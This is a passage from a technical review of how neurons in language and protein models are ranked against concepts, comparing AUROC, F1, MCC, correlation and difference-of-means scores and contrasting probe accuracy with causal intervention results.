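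*Induction Meets Biology* uses AUROC to label neurons that had already passed another filter. The paper examines how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a missing amino acid when the protein contains a second, slightly different copy of the same segment. The filter, a gradient-based estimate of which neurons matter for this task, left 3,394 neurons in ESM-3 and 3,510 in ESM-C.

The labelled data came from about 3,000 proteins, and the list has more than 150 concepts. They include each of the 20 amino acids, 110 groups of amino acids that readily replace one another in evolution, chemical properties, and being inside a repeated segment. Neurons in early layers scored higher than those in the middle and late layers, and single amino acids were the most common match throughout.

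In these models a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and reversing the AUROC for negative activations lets a neuron score well for a concept at either extreme. For example, neuron 788 in layer 8 of ESM-3 has positive activations on phenylalanine and negative ones on the chemically similar tyrosine. A plain AUROC would rank it near the bottom for tyrosine. But each neuron is assigned only one concept, so even the reversed score records only one of this neuron's two responses.

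The study uses two cut-offs on the score. It requires an AUROC of at least 0.75 when it compares the models or averages the importance of groups of neurons. It requires 0.99 for a few very specific concepts, such as the one token in the other copy that lines up with the missing amino acid. The stricter cut-off makes sense for a concept with a single positive per protein, because in a protein of 200 amino acids, an AUROC of 0.9 would typically leave about 20 other tokens ranked above the right one. The neuron that the study found for the matching token, in layer 38 of ESM-3, scores 0.993, which leaves one or two.

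As a baseline, the study replaced each concept with a random set of tokens of the same size and again recorded each neuron's best AUROC. This controls for the fact that a neuron's best score tends to rise with the number of concepts tried. The paper reports the result in words, saying that almost all neurons did "far above random". By a rough calculation, chance moves the AUROC for a set of 3,000 tokens by only about 0.005 in either direction, so the best of 150 random sets should be near 0.52. Any neuron with some sensitivity to amino acids can easily beat that, so the 0.75 cut-off, which is a judgement call, matters more than the baseline.

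High scores do allow a direct comparison between the two models. A neuron in layer 2 of ESM-3 scores 0.997 on proline and glycine together, the two amino acids that disrupt helices. The study found no neuron in ESM-C above 0.75 for that pair, and suggests that the difference may come from ESM-3's additional training on protein structure.

### Correlation and the difference of means

Two other scores also do without a cut-off, but they use the size of the activations and not just their order. The simpler is the difference of class means, which Gurnee and colleagues used to filter neurons. Neuron A averages 5.33 on the bird sentences and 2 on the others, a difference of 3.33. The other is the Pearson correlation between the activation and a label of one or zero, and it is closely related:

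r = (difference of means / s) × √(p × (1 − p))

Here s is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations over all the text and p is the prevalence. For neuron A, r is 3.33 / 2.86 × 0.46, or 0.53. Prevalence is the same for every neuron scored on the same data, so ranking neurons by correlation gives the same order as ranking them by the difference of means divided by s.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, rank by the difference without dividing. They use a method that Antverg and Belinkov had proposed, which adds up the absolute differences between a concept's mean activation and the mean for every other label:

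score(z) = Σ |mean(z) − mean(z′)|, over all labels z′ other than z

With only two labels, this is the absolute value of the plain difference. Lo and colleagues chose it because it requires no trained probe and its speed depends only on averaging and sorting. They also argue that it copes with noisy activations, since units with large contributions for a concept will stand out. They then convert ranks into a "saliency", in which the top hundred neurons all get 1.0, whatever their differences.

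The difference of means depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. Multiplying them by ten multiplies the difference by ten but leaves the neuron's AUROC, average precision and correlation unchanged. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.5 on every bird sentence and 0.1 on everything else. It orders the text perfectly, but its difference of means is 0.4, so that score ranks it far below neuron A, which gets 4 of the 21 pairs wrong.

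The difference of means also depends on an arbitrary scaling of the model's weights. In the gated feed-forward layers of Llama and the ESM models, an activation is the product of two parts, σ(g) × u, where g and u are different weighted sums of the same input. If the weights behind u are made ten times larger and the neuron's outgoing weights ten times smaller, the model computes the same output for every text, but the neuron's difference of means becomes ten times larger. Because the score changes while the model's behaviour stays the same, it can't be measuring the neuron's role in that behaviour.

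The difference of means can still do well, as it did for Gurnee and colleagues. They applied it within one layer at a time, where neurons may have similar enough scales to keep the problem small. Ranking neurons across a whole model is riskier because their scales may differ more.

Correlation removes the effect of a neuron's scale but remains sensitive to extreme values. Neuron A's second-highest activation is 6, on a sentence that isn't about birds. If it were 60, the correlation would drop from 0.53 to −0.12. AUROC would drop only from 0.81 to 0.76, because the change puts just one more pair in the wrong order. Whether this stability is useful depends on what the score is for, since later layers receive the activation itself, not its rank.

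Controlling the text more tightly can reduce such accidents. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* computes a correlation-based score from pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ in one respect, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". It scores every neuron in a Qwen3 model at the last token, averages the scores by layer, and groups the neurons from the layers where the average peaks. The peaks are in early layers for syntax and word forms, and in middle and late layers for concepts.

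### What an ordering leaves open

Average precision and AUROC depend only on the order of the activations. Neuron A's scores would stay the same if its ten activations kept their order but all lay between 5.00 and 5.09, even though the rest of the model would then receive almost the same signal from every sentence. Neither score identifies an activation at which the neuron signals the concept.

Anyone who wants to switch a neuron on has to find an activation value for it separately, and papers that rank neurons the same way have chosen different values. In 2020, Suau and colleagues used the median activation on sentences containing the concept, and in their 2021 follow-up they used the mean. *Psychological Concept Neurons* used the 99th percentile.

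A neuron's score can also overstate its usefulness to later layers when the ranking uses the sum before the non-linearity, as that study does. A neuron might have a sum of −6 on every statement about extraversion and −9 on every other statement. Its average precision is perfect, but the non-linearity turns both values into numbers very close to zero, so later layers get almost nothing from this neuron that could help tell the two kinds of statement apart.

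## The case against reading a score as meaning

F1, MCC, average precision and AUROC all measure how closely a neuron's activation follows a label that a researcher attached to the text. Saying that the neuron represents the concept also implies that the model relies on the activation as a sign of the concept and would behave differently if the activation changed. A score can't establish this, because it is calculated without the model's output. In the extreme case, a neuron could separate extraversion statements perfectly but pass almost nothing about them to later layers. *CRANE* (2026), a study of neurons in multilingual models, argues that earlier searches for language-specific neurons typically equate selective activation with functional importance.

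### Encoded information and used information

A neuron encodes a concept if someone can tell from its activation whether the concept is present. The model uses that information if changing the activation changes the output in a way related to the concept.

A network can easily encode things it doesn't use. Layers add to the hidden state, so information that an early layer needed may remain long after its last use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions such leftovers. The concept is also already present in the input, and many transformations of the input will preserve some trace of it. Wilam (2026) tested a code model with random weights in *Calibrated concept profiles*. The probes had to tell whether a Python token such as "for" had its usual role or a different one, such as being part of a comment or a name. Using all the neurons in one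 layer, they reached a median accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. The network had learned nothing about loops, so the probes must have relied on traces of the surrounding text.

Trained models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right answer. The probe succeeded 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the representation that cover the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. Ranking units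 by score can therefore miss some that affect the model's answer and promote others that don't.

The distinction between what a probe can detect and what a model uses became prominent in 2021, when Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a model's representations and measured how its behaviour changed. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's performance on a property need not correlate with the property's importance to the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes were highly accurate on properties that the model didn't need for its task.

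### A good classifier can hide a poor ranking

All of that work concerned whole representations. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov applied the objection to single neurons and measured how much a good classifier can hide a poor ranking.

The neurons in this study are the 768 numbers in a word's hidden state, not the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. The study used two old multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R. The concepts are 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages. With three layers per model, this gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

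They compared three ways of ranking the neurons:

- Linear, from Dalvi and colleagues (2019), trains a linear classifier on all 768 neurons and ranks them by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian, from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020), assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. It picks the neuron that classifies best alone, then the neuron that helps most when added to the first, and so on.
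- Probeless, their own method, is the difference of class means that Lo and colleagues later used.

They also reversed each ranking, putting the supposedly worst neurons first, and added a random order, for seven rankings in total. They then trained the Linear and Gaussian classifiers on the first neurons of each ranking, up to 150.

If accuracy reflected the ranking, good rankings should have beaten random ones and random ones should have beaten reversed ones, whichever classifier was used. That happened in almost half of the 156 combinations. In the others, one classifier, sometimes the Gaussian and sometimes the Linear, did better with random or even reversed neurons than the other did with the top neurons of its own ranking. Overall the Gaussian classifier did better, especially on small sets of neurons. With ten neurons, it was significantly more accurate on six of the seven rankings.

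Part of that advantage came from memorising words. To measure this, Antverg and Belinkov used a control task that Hewitt and Liang had introduced in 2019. It assigns each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the classifier to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, a classifier can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A classifier that scores 0.95 on tense and 0.90 on random labels has a selectivity of only 0.05. One that scores 0.90 and 0.60 has a selectivity of 0.30, and its result is better evidence that the neurons encode tense, even though its accuracy is lower. (These numbers are invented.)

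The Gaussian classifier was less selective than the Linear one in every combination beyond a certain number of neurons. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, because many of those labels cover small, fixed groups of words such as pronouns. The Linear classifier did better where few informative neurons had normally distributed activations. In some of those cases, the Gaussian classifier did worse than always guessing the most common label.

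The rankings did contain information, since in most combinations a classifier did better with the top neurons than with random ones, and better with random ones than with the reversed list. But on small sets of neurons, the Linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. Comparing two papers' results therefore can't show which ranking is better if each paper tested its ranking with its own classifier.

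### Changing the neurons

Antverg and Belinkov tested which rankings pick neurons that the model uses by changing the top neurons and recording which word the model then predicted. They ran this test in English, Spanish and French. A useful change should alter the grammatical attribute but keep the lemma, which is the word's dictionary form. If the attribute is tense, "makes" should become "made", not "prepared". They called this outcome "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV) and measured how often it occurred.

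In most combinations, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. After 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The three rankings hardly differed under this test.

A second method, translation, worked much better. It moves each chosen neuron from its average for one label towards its average for another:

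new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new label − mean for the old label)

The factor α is 8 for the top neuron and decreases for lower-ranked neurons. On Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons produced errors on 49% of words. The intended error, the right lemma with the wrong gender, made up 37% of all predictions. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced errors on 1% of words, none of them the intended error.

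The table gives the CLWV rate in M-BERT for four of the combinations, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons changed is in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tense, layer 12 | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) | 0.46 (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) | 0.40 (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 0.29 (50) | 0.25 (80) | 0.37 (50) |
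| French number, layer 12 | 0.07 (110) | 0.11 (150) | 0.33 (120) |

In M-BERT, Probeless had the highest rate in 19 of the 24 combinations tested this way, Linear in 5 and Gaussian in none. Yet Gaussian had given the best small sets for probing, and Probeless had usually done worse than the other two. Choosing a ranking by probe accuracy would therefore have selected the one whose neurons gave the least control over the output. In XLM-R, Probeless and Linear were closer: Probeless led in 11 combinations, Linear led in 8 and they tied in 5. Gaussian again led in none.

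Part of Probeless's success may come from how it was tested. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and Probeless ranks neurons by the same difference, so its top neurons are moved the most. Antverg and Belinkov found a more serious version of this fault in earlier work, where the test resembled one of the methods being tested. The comparison between Linear and Gaussian is less affected by this problem, and Linear had the higher rate in 20 of the 24 M-BERT combinations.

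### Rankings that disagree

Nobody has a list of the neurons that truly represent "noun", so we can't check a ranking against the correct answer. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing rankings with one another instead, on the assumption that neurons that several methods find are more informative.

They first showed why classifier accuracy is a poor substitute. On part-of-speech concepts in BERT, a linear classifier reached an accuracy of 0.81 with 30 random neurons and 0.92 with 100. With 100 neurons from the four rankings they tested this way, it reached between 0.95 and 0.98, so choosing neurons at random gave most of the accuracy.

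The comparison covers six methods in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, which are again models from well before 2025. Average overlap compares a method's list of top neurons with each other method's list. It divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either, then averages the results. NeuronVote merges the other methods' lists into one, giving more weight to neurons near the top, and measures the method's overlap with the merged list. The figures below are for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

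| Method | What it ranks by | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probeless | difference of class means | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| LCA | weights in a linear probe, with the Lasso and Ridge penalties combined | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Lasso | weights in a linear probe, with a penalty that drives most of them to zero | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Ridge | weights in a linear probe, with a penalty that spreads them over correlated neurons | 0.18 | 0.36 |
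| IoU | overlap between the neuron's firing and the concept | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian | greedy choice by a Gaussian classifier | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Random order | nothing | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Probeless agrees most with the other methods and Gaussian agrees least. Probeless's lead was larger in the last layer, where LCA and Lasso dropped sharply. According to the abstract, ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this describes the closest pairs, such as Probeless and LCA at 66%. An average overlap of 0.27 means two lists of 30 would have about 13 neurons in common. This is far more than chance, but a researcher who studied the top 30 from one method would miss more than half of the top 30 from another.

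IoU and F1 rank neurons in the same order at a given threshold, so the IoU result matters most to anyone who ranks by F1. IoU and Probeless both score each neuron separately and train no classifier, yet their lists of neurons overlapped by at most 30%. Fan and colleagues suggest that IoU may favour neurons that often exceed the threshold whether or not the concept is present.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are correct, as the paper partly concedes. Similar methods raise one another's scores and can rank above a better method, and three of the six here are the same linear probe with different penalties. A method that alone found the right neurons would get a low score. All six also work from activations and labels, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the model uses the neurons they select.

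### The reply from one-neuron probes

Gurnee and colleagues used one-neuron probes, and an optimal search for small groups, so that a strong classifier would not make a ranking look better than it is. Antverg and Belinkov note that finding the best group of neurons is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as the number of neurons grows. Finding the best single neuron, though, only requires trying each one. The neuron with the highest F1 is then by definition the best one-neuron classifier on that data.

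This separates the ranking from the classifier but doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. Proving that a neuron has the highest possible score only establishes a fact about activations and labels. The Gaussian method also tries every neuron when it makes its first choice, and its ranking did worst under intervention. Only changing the neuron, as in the ablations of the German neuron, can show whether the model uses it.

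Methods that score one neuron at a time can still produce different rankings, as IoU and Probeless do. A cut-off can't memorise a list of words, but the neuron may respond to a handful of very common ones. If those words make up much of the positive class, the neuron will score well without responding to the concept in general. Labels assigned to words at random would therefore still be a useful control. If the best neuron for these meaningless labels reached an F1 of 0.60, a best score of 0.65 on the real concept would be unimpressive.

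### Newer models

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to Antverg and Belinkov's interventions in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* They had five models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. Their "neurons" are single dimensions of the output of an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. Within a few heads that mattered for the task, they ranked these dimensions in two ways. For the causal ranking, they set a dimension to zero and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. For the other, they sorted activations into eight bins and measured how much knowing the bin reduced uncertainty about the label.

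The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were in the same head but at different dimensions, and in the last they were in different heads. Requiring the same neuron to come first is a strict test, because a near-tie can go either way, and each model had only one run. Still, in four of the models the top causal neuron was an excellent classifier, with an AUROC of at least 0.97, while random neurons averaged 0.65 to 0.75. In Qwen3-8B, the top causal neuron scored 0.67, no better than a random choice, although the whole head classified perfectly. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons may carry overlapping versions of the signal.

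Such overlap also makes it hard to say which neurons a probe has found. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported a small set of feed-forward neurons whose activity distinguishes hallucinated answers from faithful ones. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. The probes still detected hallucinations well on biomedical questions (AUROC 0.97) and trivia (0.81), but less well on a third set (0.63). The choice of neurons was much less reliable. Of the 22 neurons the probes selected, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron left out. Refitting on resampled data gave lists with an average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69. Replacing the Lasso penalty with the Ridge penalty kept at most a quarter of the neurons.

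The Lasso penalty explains much of this. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the probe can reduce its total weight by keeping one and dropping the other, and which one it keeps depends on small chance differences in the data. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time would list both, usually close together, but would still give no reason to prefer the higher one.

Changing the baseline can also change which neurons rank highest. Wilam scored 147,456 feed-forward neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model from 2024, by how strongly they respond to a Python construct in its proper role. Each response was measured relative to the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code, calculated separately for 20 kinds of position in a prompt. With coarser groupings of positions, the median overlap with the original top 5% of neurons was 0.73 to 0.87. The coarser grouping changed the top 5% more than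 a fresh draw of prompts did for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, depending on the grouping.

As a group, the neurons on Wilam's list did affect the output. Wilam zeroed them at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. At the end of the main training run, for 14 of the 16 constructs tested, this hurt the model's predictions more than zeroing random sets of the same size. But each set contained 7,373 neurons, so the result doesn't show that any particular neuron on the list mattered.

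## What F1 and MCC reward and hide

Testing a neuron by changing its activation takes far longer than counting how often it fires, so in practice researchers use a score to choose which neurons to test. F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) rank neurons in almost the same order when the concept is rare, so the choice between them matters little in that case. They can disagree badly when the concept covers at least half of the labelled text, because F1 then gives fairly high scores to neurons that fire on nearly everything.

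### Why the two agree on rare concepts

A little algebra shows why the MCC equals the Pearson correlation between the "neuron fires" and "concept present" columns. With N labelled items, the columns have means (TP + FP) / N and (TP + FN) / N. Their covariance is the share of items on which both columns hold a one, minus the product of the means:

TP / N − (TP + FP)(TP + FN) / N² = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / N²

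The two sides are equal because N is the sum of the four cells, so most terms cancel after expansion. A column of ones and zeros with mean m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). This is √((TP + FP)(TN + FN)) / N for the firing and √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)) / N for the concept. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations removes N and leaves the MCC formula. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for classifiers, traces the same coefficient to Yule in 1912.

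*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives another form of the MCC, which makes the link to precision and recall easier to see:

MCC = √(precision × recall × specificity × NPV) − √((1 − precision)(1 − recall)(1 − specificity)(1 − NPV))

Specificity is the share of negatives on which the neuron is silent. NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of items the neuron is silent on that lack the concept. Both are close to 1 when most of the text lacks the concept and the neuron is silent on it. The first root is then close to √(precision × recall), and the second is close to zero. For the made-up French neuron with 930 true negatives, specificity is 0.979 and NPV is 0.989, so the MCC is 0.719 − 0.004 = 0.715, close to the √(precision × recall) of 0.730.

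Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that the MCC tends to the square root of precision times recall as true negatives grow and the other three counts stay fixed. Crall's example is object detection, where nobody can sensibly count the boxes a detector correctly didn't draw. Ecologists had already noticed the limit when measuring how often two species occur together. They didn't want a comparison of two meadow flowers to change because somebody added sites in swamps and cities. A French neuron raises the same issue. With only 30 true negatives, its MCC would be 0.41. Adding 900 tokens of computer code on which it doesn't activate would raise its MCC to 0.71, while its F1 would remain 0.73.

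Near the limit, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, while F1 is their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is 6% lower than the geometric mean when either precision or recall is twice the other, and 20% lower when one is four times the other. F1 therefore penalizes neurons with unequal precision and recall more than MCC does, which can change the ranking. A neuron with precision 1.0 and recall 0.3 has an F1 of 0.46 and a geometric mean of 0.55, so it ranks below a neuron with 0.5 for both by F1 but above it by geometric mean. The Romance-language neuron described earlier ranks above the French-noun neuron on both measures, with an F1 of 0.50 compared with 0.39 and an MCC of 0.55 compared with 0.48.

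A rare concept doesn't guarantee that F1 and MCC agree, because the true negatives must also greatly outnumber the errors. A neuron that fires on 80% of the text gains false positives as more text is added, so its MCC stays well below √(precision × recall). Such a neuron scores badly on both measures when the concept is rare, so the disagreement seldom affects the top of a ranking.

Intersection over union (IoU) always ranks neurons in the same order as F1 at the same cut-offs, but the two can rank methods differently when scores are averaged over several concepts. If one method finds neurons with IoUs of 0.50 and 0.50 for two concepts, and another finds neurons with 0.10 and 0.95, the second has the higher mean IoU (0.53 against 0.50) but the lower mean F1 (0.58 against 0.67).

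### Where they disagree

Researchers often build a labelled set with as many negatives as positives. Suppose there are 100 of each. A broad neuron fires on all the positives and 80 of the negatives, and a selective one fires on 55 positives and 5 negatives:

| The neuron fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 positives and 80 negatives | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
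| 55 positives and 5 negatives | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| everything | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

F1 puts the broad neuron slightly ahead and MCC puts the selective one far ahead. The last row explains why. A neuron that fires on every item knows nothing about the concept, yet its F1 is 0.67, and the broad neuron improves on that by only 0.05. (The MCC in that row is strictly 0 / 0, with 0 as the usual convention.)

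More generally, take a neuron whose firing is unrelated to the concept. If it fires on a share q of the items and the concept has prevalence p, its expected precision is p and its expected recall is q, so its F1 is about

2pq / (p + q)

An unrelated neuron's F1 grows with its firing rate q and reaches 2p / (1 + p) at q = 1, where p is the concept's prevalence. This maximum is 0.67 at 50% prevalence, 0.18 at 10% and 0.02 at 1%. The effect may account for part of the F1 of 0.573 that Gurnee and colleagues found for a randomly chosen neuron. The MCC of an unrelated neuron is about zero whatever its firing rate.

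F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If we swap the classes, so that a neuron predicts the concept's absence by not firing, the broad neuron's F1 falls to 0.33 and the selective neuron's rises to 0.79, while their MCCs don't change. This matters for a pair such as singular and plural, where neither is the natural positive class. It matters little for "is in French", because we want a neuron that detects French rather than its absence.

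When the concept is rarer, F1 and MCC no longer disagree about these two neurons, and both rank the selective one higher. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, and the same firing rates within each class, the broad neuron has an F1 of 0.02 and an MCC of 0.05, while the selective neuron has an F1 of 0.17 and an MCC of 0.22. Both of the selective neuron's scores are still low, which shows that it is a poor detector on such text.

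### Prevalence changes the scores and the order

Recall and the false-positive rate, which is the share of negatives on which the neuron fires, each describe one class. Adding more text of the same kind to either class leaves them roughly unchanged. Precision mixes the classes, so every score that contains it depends on prevalence. For the MCC, the dependence is

MCC = (recall − false-positive rate) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

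where p is again the prevalence and q the share of all items on which the neuron fires. The table applies this to two invented neurons. The sensitive neuron has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The strict neuron has a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.0005.

| Prevalence | Sensitive: F1 | Sensitive: MCC | Strict: F1 | Strict: MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
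| 10% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On balanced data, the sensitive neuron scores higher than the strict neuron on both F1 and MCC. When the concept is present in only 0.1% of examples, the sensitive neuron produces about eleven false positives for every true positive, and the strict neuron ranks well above it, even though each neuron's firing rate within each class is unchanged. A balanced dataset can therefore put the wrong neuron first for someone who cares about ordinary text, and switching from F1 to MCC doesn't fix this.

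AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, because it compares positives with negatives one pair at a time. If we know only whether the neuron fired on each item, AUROC is (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, which gives 0.95 for the sensitive neuron and 0.75 for the strict one at every prevalence. This helps when comparing datasets with different shares of positives, but at 0.1% prevalence the sensitive neuron still has the higher AUROC despite its eleven false alarms per detection. Average precision falls as prevalence falls, because it averages precisions.

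A researcher can measure recall and the false-positive rate on a balanced set, then calculate the neuron's F1 or MCC at a realistic prevalence. The arithmetic is simple, but the set needs enough negatives to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.01 from one of 0.0005. The calculation also assumes that these negatives resemble those in ordinary text. Without this correction, scores for concepts of different prevalence aren't directly comparable, because equally good detectors could have an F1 of 0.62 on one concept and 0.90 on another.

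### The dispute over MCC

Most of the case for preferring MCC to F1 comes from outside interpretability. Chicco and Jurman argued in 2020 that a score should be high only when a classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right. F1 can be high even when most of the negatives are wrong, because its formula leaves out true negatives. In one of their examples, 91 patients are sick and 9 are healthy, and a classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy ones as sick. Its F1 is 0.95 and its MCC is −0.03. In another example, with 50 patients in each group, a classifier that labels 47 of the sick patients and 45 of the healthy ones as sick has an F1 of 0.66 and an MCC of 0.07.

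Chicco and Jurman give six such examples, and F1 is misleading only in these two, where positives make up at least half of the data. In the two where positives are about a tenth of the data, both scores are low, with an F1 of 0.17 and an MCC of −0.19 in one, and 0.29 and 0.31 in the other. They conclude that F1 is reliable on balanced data and misleading on imbalanced data, but their examples support a narrower rule, that F1 is risky when positives are common. Positives are common when neurons are ranked on balanced sets, but rarely when they are ranked on natural text.

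They also computed both scores for all 21,084,251 possible confusion matrices of 500 items and found a correlation of 0.78 between them. This correlation gives every matrix equal weight, including those with almost no negatives, so it is a poor guide to rankings on rare concepts. They estimate that for an F1 of φ the MCC lies roughly between φ − 1 and φ. The upper end is too low, since the sensitive neuron at 0.1% prevalence has an MCC of 0.27 and an F1 of 0.15. The true ceiling is √(φ / (2 − φ)), which a neuron approaches when its recall is perfect and true negatives are plentiful.

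The choice of score changed the ranking of five classifiers in their test on gene data from 62 people, 40 of them with colon cancer. Gradient boosting came first by MCC (0.55, with an F1 of 0.81). The nearest-neighbour method came first by F1 (0.87, with an MCC of 0.48), because it caught 92% of the cancers while recognising only 52% of the healthy people. The order of the classifiers is uncertain, because each test set had about twelve people and the results are averages over ten runs without standard deviations. But one would expect the two scores to differ here, since positives were again the majority.

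Crall notes that Powers had already recommended MCC over F1, and *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) repeats the criticism that F1 is biased because it ignores true negatives. When ranking neurons, ignoring true negatives is partly an advantage, because their number depends on how much irrelevant text the researcher collected.

MCC also depends on prevalence, so a neuron with fixed recall and a fixed false-positive rate gets a different MCC on a different mix of text, as in the table above. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) plots lines of equal MCC on a graph of recall against the false-positive rate, and they are ellipses whose shape depends on prevalence. Chicco and Jurman's claim that MCC is unaffected by class imbalance therefore needs qualifying. They acknowledge that MCC can be undefined or fluctuate widely in extreme cases.

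In 2020, Chicco and Jurman advised people without a threshold to check both AUPRC and AUROC, with more weight on AUPRC. Their 2023 paper, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, proposed MCC as the standard instead of AUROC. That replacement isn't straightforward for neurons, because MCC needs a threshold and neurons don't come with one. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of metrics for clinical AI, still finds no universally agreed standard. On balanced labels, MCC is the safer default for ranking neurons. A report that uses F1 there should at least include 2p / (1 + p), the F1 of a neuron that fires on every example, where p is the fraction of positive examples.

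### Labels that miss part of the concept, or cover too much

F1 passed two sanity tests in which Oikarinen and colleagues corrupted the labels of each neuron's best or known concept. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. A useful score should drop in both tests. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and set the pass mark at 90% of neurons.

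The study covered eight settings, six with image models and two with GPT-2. The table gives average rates, with the names translated so that the neuron is always the classifier and the concept is the ground truth.

| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when labels doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
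| Pearson correlation with raw activations | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference of class means | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Recall fails the missing-labels test because a random half of the positives has, on average, the same recall as the whole, so recall rises about as often as it falls. Precision fails the extra-labels test because new positives can only turn false positives into true ones, so precision can't fall. F1 passes both tests on average, but not for every set of neurons. In an image classifier trained to recognise places, missing labels lowered F1 for only 57% of output neurons, compared with 99% for correlation.

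Oikarinen and colleagues also simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, at prevalences from about 50% down to 0.01%. These cases can be worked out exactly. Let p be the prevalence before anyone changes the labels. With half the labels missing, the neuron still fires on a share p of the items, but only half of those count as true positives:

TP = p/2, FP = p/2, FN = 0, TN = 1 − p

Putting these into the MCC formula gives

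MCC = (p/2)(1 − p) / √(p × p/2 × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / (2 − p))

With the labels doubled, TP = p, FN = p, FP = 0 and TN = 1 − 2p, which gives

MCC = p(1 − 2p) / √(p × 2p × (1 − 2p) × (1 − p)) = √((1 − 2p) / (2 − 2p))

The other scores follow from the same counts:

| Score of a perfect neuron | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| MCC | √((1 − p) / (2 − p)) | √((1 − 2p) / (2 − 2p)) |
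| Average precision | 1/2 | 1/2 + p |
| AUROC | 1 − p / (4 − 2p) | 3/4 |

For a rare concept, both MCC formulas give about 0.71, a clear drop from 1. The study doesn't list MCC among its 18 metrics, but its Pearson correlation row for this simulation is the MCC rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because firing and labels are both yes-or-no. The figures in that row agree with the two formulas. In the tests on real neurons, correlation was computed from the raw activations, so its 99% pass rates don't apply to MCC.

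AUROC hardly changes when labels are missing and the prevalence p is small. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it falls from 1 to 0.9997. The neuron now fires on as many negatives as positives, but those negatives are a tiny fraction of all negatives. Accuracy fails for the same reason. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that imbalance causes most of the failures in their tests.

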